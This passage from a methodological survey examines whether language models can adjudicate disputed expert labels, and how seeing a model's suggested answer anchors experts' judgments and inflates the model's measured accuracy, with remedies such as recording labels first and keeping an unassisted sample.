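Another approach is to have models act out the discussion the experts would have had and use the outcome as the final label. He and colleagues tried this before they developed their method for revising codebooks. Their two education experts had separately labeled 825 remarks by mathematics tutors, disagreed on 336, and then reached a consensus through discussion. This gave the researchers a record of the experts' decision on each disputed remark.

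For each of the 336 remarks, two copies of GPT-4o started with the experts' original labels and debated for up to ten rounds. In one version, each copy also received a persona drawn from the corresponding expert's doctoral thesis. The debates matched the experts' consensus on 47.6% of the remarks when the copies had personas and 52.1% when they didn't. Choosing one of the two original labels at random would have matched the consensus up to half the time.

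The researchers counted a debate as wrong if it ended without agreement, which happened 36 times with personas and 38 times without. Among the debates that reached agreement, the match rates were about 53% with personas and 59% without. That is still a poor substitute for asking the experts, who could have reviewed the unresolved cases.

The result was probably poor in part because the models had the experts' labels but not their reasons. They had to invent arguments for each side, and the one they invented for clinician D's label might not mention the dose. The real experts also set aside cases they couldn't resolve and returned to them after improving the codebook, so some of their decisions relied on distinctions that didn't exist when they chose their first labels.

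Personas didn't make the models behave much like different experts either, so two personas on one model are a weak replacement for two people. In a separate test with four models, each model gave similar labels whichever persona it had, with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.90 between personas. Different models with the same persona agreed less, with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.64.

### Why disputed items are the hardest test

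A model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it adjudicates. Suppose a model is right on 90% of all items. If the experts agree on 80% of the items and the model is right on 97% of those, it is right on only 62% of the items on which they disagree. The model would adjudicate only the disputed items, so its accuracy as an adjudicator would be 62%.

The experiment with tutors' remarks shows a similar drop. GPT-4o labeled all 825 remarks under each of the two personas, without seeing the experts' labels, and the two versions disagreed on 110. Debate between them produced the experts' consensus label on only 21.8% of those. On the other 715 remarks, their shared label matched the experts' consensus about 44% of the time. That is far above chance with 30 possible labels, but accuracy was lower on the disagreements, which the project needed the debate to settle.

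*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares a model judge with people at different levels of human agreement. It uses UPHELD, a dataset of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Language models wrote the next turn of each conversation. Five annotators, hired through the freelancing platform Upwork, then compared each result with the scriptwriter's own version and judged whether it was a reasonable continuation. The table shows how often a model judge matched the annotators' most common answer.

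| Annotators who gave the most common answer | Match on a five-point scale | Match with a yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 63% | 93% |

The lower match rates can mean that the model judged those items badly or that the items have no firm answer. When only two of five people gave the winning answer, most of the annotators didn't match it either, and another five people might well have chosen differently. This is a reason for an expert panel to allow "no settled answer" as an outcome where experts hold different standards.

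Letting the model think longer doesn't reliably solve the problem. On expert-labeled items in general, Tseng and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step, or taking the most common answer from several runs, improved accuracy only slightly and sometimes reduced it. Models trained to reason were not significantly better in most settings. A project would need to repeat the comparison with current models, preferably on disputed items alone.

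### When neither label is right

An adjudicator that can only choose between two labels will fail whenever both are wrong. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark by Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, estimates how often this happens, although the disagreements are again between models. It contains 800 claims from reviews of machine-learning papers, such as a complaint that the paper lacks a certain experiment. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labeled every claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine.

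The models proposed labels twice, once from the discussion between the paper's authors and reviewers, and once from the paper itself. When the models disagreed, a person read the relevant material and both labels, without knowing which model had produced which, and either chose one or assigned a third.

| Arbitrator's decision | Labels from the discussion | Labels from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Number of disagreements | 320 | 341 |
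| GPT-5-mini was right | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Neither was right | 8.1% | 10.3% |

An adjudicator limited to the two existing labels could therefore match the arbitrator in at most about 90% to 92% of these cases. The true limit may be somewhat lower, since a person who sees two suggested labels may be reluctant to reject both. Allowing a third label makes sense, but the results from opinion analysis suggest that an expert should check any third label a model proposes.

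On the labels taken from the discussion, the models disagreed slightly more often on objective claims (41.4%) than on subjective ones (38.2%). Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that checking an objective claim often requires finding one specific fact in a long document, and that two models may look at different passages. Asking each expert to point to the relevant sentence would help an adjudicator with such disputes.

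The choice of evidence had an even larger effect. After arbitration, the label based on the discussion matched the label based on the paper for only 175 of the 800 claims (21.9%). In many cases the authors had replied to a claim that the paper alone couldn't settle. A model adjudicator that receives less material than the experts may be answering a different question. If clinician D checked the prescribing information, the model needs it too.

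### Who sets the reference label in medical studies

Clinical trials, reviews of patient records and systematic reviews of research already rely on adjudicators, so they are natural places to test a model as an adjudicator. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested a specialized model on 1,046 short accounts of interviews with patients in a heart-disease trial. The model identified events such as deaths and hospitalizations before the formal adjudication, and it outperformed human adjudicators in a simulated comparison. The strength of such evidence depends on who set the reference labels and whether they had seen any model's answers.

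Some studies build the reference from a model's output. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, 22 medically trained reviewers started with ChatGPT's answers about patients' notes and corrected the errors they found. This is faster than starting from a blank form, but any error a reviewer overlooked became part of the reference, and the study then scored it as correct.

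*Beyond human gold standards* used a less direct version of this approach. Two health professionals classified research abstracts and extracted sample sizes, and a third settled their disagreements. If more than four models agreed on a different answer, a fourth reviewer read the models' justifications and revised the label. The extra review can correct mistakes, but like the review of the dictionary-sense test, it tends to move labels toward the models' answers and raise their scores.

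In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, specialists in gum disease set the reference labels without seeing any model output. Two of them classified each patient and disagreed on 12 cases. They resolved five by discussion, and a third specialist decided the other seven. For privacy reasons, the third specialist read only the short case summaries that the models had received, while the first two had used full charts and X-rays, so those seven labels rest on less evidence than the others.

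Adjudication can also show that a definition is unclear. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained people examined each article and an expert settled their differences. The team corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels it audited and found that many of the original labels reflected disagreement about definitions rather than carelessness. A model that applied the intended definition would have scored badly against the uncorrected labels.

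Excluding difficult items can distort a comparison in the other direction. The myeloma study dropped questions that both annotators had declined to answer and those that the hematologist also declined. This is reasonable, since those questions have no label to compare with, but the remaining questions are probably easier than the ones an adjudicator would see in practice.

A model in one of these studies may be adding a vote to the panel rather than adjudicating. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and two people applied the same inclusion criteria for three orthopedic reviews. A third opinion like this can break a tie. To test adjudication, a project would give the model both people's conflicting decisions and reasons, then compare its ruling with that of specialists who hadn't seen the model's.

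### How much time a proposed label saves

The best measurement of how much time a model saves trained experts comes from a task slightly different from adjudication. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Global Terrorism Database, who read news reports and record details of each attack. A model suggested values for these details, and the experts adopted 60% of the suggestions. With the model, they recorded the details in 25% less time.

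The experts handled nine kinds of detail across 212 groups of reports. They adopted the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only 40%. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to the instructions, since "location" could mean anything from a region to a particular building. The models also lacked the database's rules for choosing between overlapping categories. An adjudicating model would especially need such rules, because experts often disagree where categories overlap.

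The models often supplied details that weren't in the reports. When information such as the number of casualties was missing, most of the models marked it as unavailable in only about a quarter of cases. An expert who checks the suggested value against the report can catch an invented number, but a project that accepts the model's label as final would store it.

Experts can also adopt suggestions that are wrong. Experts who worked without the suggestions gave the same value as the model more than 55% of the time, so those who saw them would probably have chosen many of the adopted values anyway. They may have adopted the rest because the suggestions helped them or because seeing an answer swayed them.

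These suggestions were first-pass values, and the time saved on a dispute could be different. An expert may be able to accept a country name at a glance, but may have to reread the whole answer to judge whether clinician D is right about the dose. Even if the 25% saving carried over to disputes, it would apply only to the adjudicator's time. Suppose five clinicians each spend four minutes on an answer and an adjudicator spends another six. A 25% saving on adjudication would be 1.5 of the 26 minutes, or about 6%. Letting the model decide alone would save all six minutes, or about 23%, but no expert would check its label.

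## How a visible model answer changes the experts' labels

Experts who check a proposed label see the model's answer before settling on their own, as do clinicians who read a model's argument or its comments on their dispute. This can cause anchoring, where the answer seen first pulls their judgment toward it. Anchoring is hard to notice in the finished labels because anchored experts tend to agree more with each other and feel more confident.

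### Anchoring and good reasons to change a label

Experts who change a label after seeing the model's may be right to do so. If the model flags the dose as too high, clinician A might switch to "error" after checking the limit, or might sensibly defer to the model because it has a better record on doses. But A might also switch just because "error" was already on the screen, which is anchoring. A's final label is the same in all three cases, so the rate at which experts agree with a model can't show how much of the agreement is due to anchoring.

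Items that the model labels incorrectly and items with several defensible labels are more informative. When the model is wrong, an expert who switches from a correct label to the model's loses accuracy, whatever the reason for the switch. When several labels are defensible, there is no single right answer to learn from the model, so a large shift toward its label is probably anchoring.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how far people follow a model. The switch fraction is how often they drop their first answer for the model's. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is

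(final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, then sees a model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. Neither measure shows whether it was wise to change the estimate.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted good and bad changes to physicians' answers separately. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of a language model that searches medical literature and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept the right answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

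These physicians were fairly selective, but they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. By the earlier formula for the effect of a model's arguments, any panel with these rates would become more accurate if it started below about 92% accuracy. That threshold would be lower with a model that made more mistakes.

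### Suggestions when several labels are defensible

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect labels that depend on interpretation. The study recruited 410 lay annotators online, and they made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and vaccines. Annotators chose from 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a theme became a label if at least three of them chose it.

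One group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's choices, one as a list of suggested tags, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as answers already highlighted in the form. A fifth group saw a list from Llama 3.1.

| Suggestions | Average time per excerpt |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3 seconds |
| GPT-4's tags, listed | 78.0 seconds |
| GPT-4's tags, listed and marked as AI | 78.8 seconds |
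| GPT-4's tags, already highlighted | 66.2 seconds |
| Llama's tags, listed | 91.1 seconds |

The suggestions didn't save time. They may not have added much time either, since annotators who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The annotators' labels moved much closer to the model's when they saw its suggestions. The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the display. Telling people that the tags came from AI did not prevent the shift. Unanimity increased most when the answers were highlighted in advance, with all five annotators choosing 38% of GPT-4's tags, compared with 8% when they worked without help.

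The shift also changed what a researcher would learn from the labels. "Basing decisions on data" was among the rarest themes in the unassisted labels, appearing in 4 of 200 excerpts. When annotators saw GPT-4's list, they applied the theme to 19. A health department reading the assisted labels might conclude that data had persuaded many more people to get vaccinated.

Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but there was no sign that they did. Their failure rate on simple check questions didn't change significantly, so they were still paying attention. Because the themes are open to interpretation, the experiment can't establish that the assisted labels were worse. But people who reviewed every suggestion, and were free to reject it, still produced labels much closer to the model's than people who worked without suggestions. Schroeder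 and colleagues note that specialists might hold to their own readings more firmly.

### Scoring a model against labels it has influenced

Projects often use reviewed labels as the reference when they measure a model's accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues calculated how much this can inflate the model's score. Using the same GPT-4 tags in both calculations, they found an average F1 score of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, also with its tags unchanged.

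Scoring a model against a panel that saw its answers is circular, because the model influenced the labels used to judge it. Suppose a model and an unassisted panel would agree on 70 of 100 yes-or-no items. If the panel sees the model's labels first and adopts 15 of the 30 it would have disagreed with, the model's score rises to 85. The rise is deserved if the model's labels helped the panel correct 15 real mistakes and spurious if they anchored the panel, but the final labels would be the same in both cases.

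The bias can also make a project choose the wrong model. Suppose a rival model would agree with the unassisted panel on 75 items, including 10 of the 15 on which the panel switched labels. Against the new labels, the rival loses those 10 items and gains the other 5, so its score falls to 70. It now trails by 15 points, even though it was closer to the experts' unassisted judgment, because the experts saw only the other model's answers.

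### Analysts who know the subject

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with specialists, also found that experts' labels moved closer to the model's when they saw its suggestions. Four policy experts marked the topics in transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India, each working through one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics already marked. Cohen's kappa between expert and model averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it was higher with suggestions for all four transcripts. The model's measured precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%, but these gains were circular, as they were with the lay annotators, because the model was scored against labels it had influenced.

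The experts also worked faster, at 225 words per minute instead of 96, not counting one expert who was interrupted. With only four people, the size of either effect is uncertain, and there was no separate reference for judging which labels were better.

An earlier stage of the experiment shows more clearly what experts can leave out when they see suggestions. In that stage, they listed topics from other interviews. The two who worked without suggestions listed 27 topics between them, while the two who had seen GPT-4's list of 22 settled on 12. After discussion, all four agreed on 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of those five was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended even though it took up only about 6% of the text.

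*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) adapted this design for school improvement plans and added a warning about anchoring. Six analysts assigned topics to 12 plans, some without suggestions, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with the suggestions plus an instruction to be skeptical of them.

| Measure | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
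|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Model's measured precision | 68% | 84% | 83% |
| Model's measured recall | 55% | 69% | 67% |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning hardly changed the labels. Analysts worked fastest when they had received it, but they labeled the plans with a warning last, so they may have just had more practice by then. Without the warning, suggestions saved no time. Gu and colleagues measured a 25% time saving among terrorism analysts, and the policy experts saved even more. Because the savings vary this much, a project would have to time its own experts.

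The analysts' higher kappa is weak evidence of better labels. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out that agreement can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions. They also cite earlier research in which reviewers of suggested labels made more systematic errors than people who labeled from scratch. Such errors are especially harmful on a panel, because a majority vote doesn't cancel them.

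### How much expertise protects

No study seems to have directly compared how experts and lay people label the same items with and without a language model's answer. The best evidence comes from medical experiments that compare doctors with different amounts of experience, though most of these use other kinds of AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

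| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm compared with having no suggestion. Experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

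The effect was milder among pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained specialists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an image-analysis system's estimates on the screen. Their estimates improved overall. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, a specialist whose first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing gave a second estimate on the wrong side, where the system's estimate also fell.

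The system's estimate influenced the final figure nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts with more years in the field and those who had been more confident working alone relied on it less. Nobody repeated the task without the system, so inconsistency between the two sessions could explain some of the 7%.

Training in AI doesn't fully protect people from a model's errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic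 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. No group worked without recommendations, so the trial doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

Annotators' attitudes toward AI may matter as well as their knowledge. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 lay annotators check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against company reports. People who were skeptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Attitude toward AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic traits.

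However, skepticism has a downside when the advice is usually right. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Expert panels need members who can tell good suggestions from bad ones, and a general warning to be careful doesn't teach that skill.

### When better experts make a worse panel

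Experts who copy a model's labels can each become more accurate while their panel becomes less accurate. In one hypothetical case, three experts are each right on 80% of items and a model is right on 85%, with independent errors and only two possible labels. The experts then see the model's label, and each copies it half the time, whether or not it is right.

1. Each expert's accuracy rises to 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 82.5%.
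2. When the model is right, each expert is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The majority is then right on 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of items.
3. When the model is wrong, an expert can be right only by not copying, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The majority is then right on 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of items.
4. The model is right on 85% of items, so the majority is right on 0.85 × 0.972 + 0.15 × 0.352 = 87.9% overall.

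| | Model's label hidden | Each expert copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one expert | 80% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 89.6% | 87.9% |
| Items with a unanimous label | 52% | 66% |
| Items with a unanimous wrong label | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Once experts see the model's answer, they share its mistakes instead of making their own on different items, even if they never talk to each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence on group judgments, because many people can privately consult the same authoritative source.

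Unanimous errors quadruple when the experts can see the model's answer. For most projects, this is worse than the small loss in majority accuracy, because unanimous items usually skip adjudication. If an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time settles every split vote, the final labels are 96.8% accurate with the model's answer hidden and 95.0% accurate with it visible. Showing the answer does reduce the adjudicator's work, from 48% of items to 34%.

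With the same amount of copying, the result reverses once the model is right on about 88% of items, and the panel does better with the label visible. When the model is right on 95% of items, the panel reaches 94.1%, slightly below the model alone. A weighted vote that kept the answers separate would reach 96.8%. Berger and colleagues found that readily accepting an AI system's advice can even beat their tie-breaking procedure when the system is more accurate than the people it advises, although people are poor at spotting its mistakes.

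It can also reverse if the experts copy selectively. Suppose they follow the model at the rates that Chanda and colleagues observed, adopting 64.3% of its corrections and resisting 64.6% of its mistakes. Each expert is then right on 92.9% of the items the model gets right and 51.7% of those it gets wrong, and the majority is right on 91.6% overall, compared with 89.6% for the unassisted panel. But hiding the model's label and letting its vote break ties gives 92.0%, without altering anyone's judgment. The 91.6% is also a somewhat optimistic estimate, because a convincing wrong answer would probably sway several experts on the same item.

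Finally, a model can reduce shared errors if the experts had a blind spot in common. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports that in a cancer diagnosis experiment, a score for common errors fell from 47.1 without AI to 25.7 with AI help during the task. Individual accuracy rose, and majority voting improved on it by more than it did without AI. One likely explanation is that the AI corrected mistakes that many participants had been making, leaving errors that were more individual. If all five clinicians had missed the wrong dose, seeing the model's answer could help in the same way. The copying calculation leaves out this effect because it assumes that the experts' errors were independent to begin with.

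### Recording a label before the answer appears

The most common remedy is to ask experts for a first label before showing them the model's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this before chatbots were widespread, with 19 veterinary radiologists and an AI system that marks findings on X-rays. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the system's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses, which they could then revise.

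When the system flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. The order mattered in opposite ways depending on whether the system was right. On findings with the most reliable reference labels, the accuracy of the two groups was:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output visible from the start | 96% | 62% |
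| Own diagnosis recorded first | 94% | 66% |

Because the system was usually right, overall accuracy was about the same, at 91% and 90%. With so few radiologists, small differences could easily be due to chance. Average time per image was also nearly the same (189 and 191 seconds), so asking for a diagnosis first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the system's answer revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, including about 5% of those that differed from the system's. They may have anchored on their own answers instead of the system's. They also found the system less useful.

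Experts revised their answers much more in newer experiments with language models. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues often improved their answers when they saw the model's answer after giving their own, and the dermatology physicians adopted most of the model's corrections. This may be because a language model gives reasons or sources, whereas the X-ray system showed only a flag and a confidence score. But when the model contradicted a correct answer of theirs, the dermatology physicians abandoned it about a third of the time, even though they had also recorded their own answers first.

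Having experts record a label before they see the model's answer therefore only partly protects their final label from its influence. The more dependable benefit is that the project can still take a majority vote of the independent labels, provided the database keeps them alongside the revised ones.

### Hiding the answer

A project can go further and never show the panel the model's label, while still counting it as a vote or using it to find disputed items. But then the panel can't learn from the model, so if only the model detects the wrong dose, its label is outvoted five to one.

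Sending such conflicts to an adjudicator solves that problem but creates a smaller one, because an adjudicator who knows that the model flagged every item in the queue already has a hint about the model's answer. Mixing in a random sample of items that nobody questioned would make the hint less useful and also give the project the check it needs to find errors everyone missed.

Projects that show the label anyway to save time should at least make rejecting it no more work than accepting it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some annotators had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than annotators who only had to mark the error. Paying bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A form that requires clinician A to justify in writing a rejection of "no error", but not an acceptance, would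 probably have the same problem.

### Showing evidence without a label

Experts could also see the model's evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which lay raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers focused on 280 sentences that model was unsure about, and showed different groups of raters different parts of its output.

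Search results with selected quotations worked best. They raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly worse than unaided when it was wrong. Raters who saw the reasoning without the verdict did not improve significantly overall. Explanations often reveal the conclusion, so removing the label may not be enough to hide the model's answer.

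For the clinicians, this would mean showing the relevant line of the prescribing information beside the chatbot's third sentence, without commenting on whether the dose is too high, so they would still have to compare the two themselves. The choice of line would direct their attention, but to something they can check.

The benefit may be smaller for experts. As the raters in Jain's experiments gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In a later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. Specialists who already know the maximum dose may likewise gain little from seeing it quoted.

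Evidence protects experts less against a model's errors when it comes with the model's answer. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When physicians thought they did, they adopted 76.9% of the model's corrections, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. But when the model was wrong, physicians kept only 34.8% of their own correct answers if its answer seemed supported, compared with 92.0% if it didn't. The last comparison covers only 48 decisions. The citations also may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more favorably.

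Other experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to counteract the influence of a wrong label. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, more detailed displays changed how often people followed correct advice, but not how well they distinguished it from incorrect advice.

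### Keeping an unassisted sample

However a project displays the model's answers, its experts can label a random part of the data without them. Schroeder, Choi, Akter and their colleagues could detect anchoring only because they had unassisted labels for comparison.

Suppose a project has 1,000 chatbot answers and hides the model's labels on a random 100 of them throughout. If experts agree with the model on 70% of those 100 and 85% of the other 900, the visible label is changing their judgments, since the 15-point gap is larger than the margin of error on the 70%, which is about nine points. The project can also compare how often each label occurs in the two groups, though a sample of 100 would miss small shifts in a rare label such as "error".

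The project should also use the unassisted items to measure the model's accuracy, because they avoid the circular gain, although they may still contain mistakes that the experts share. A higher agreement rate on the visible items doesn't prove that the experts are anchored, because the model may be correcting them. To find out, the project could have new experts label items on which the original experts switched from their first-pass label, without showing them the old labels or the model's. If the new experts mostly side with the first-pass labels, the project should stop showing the model's answer.
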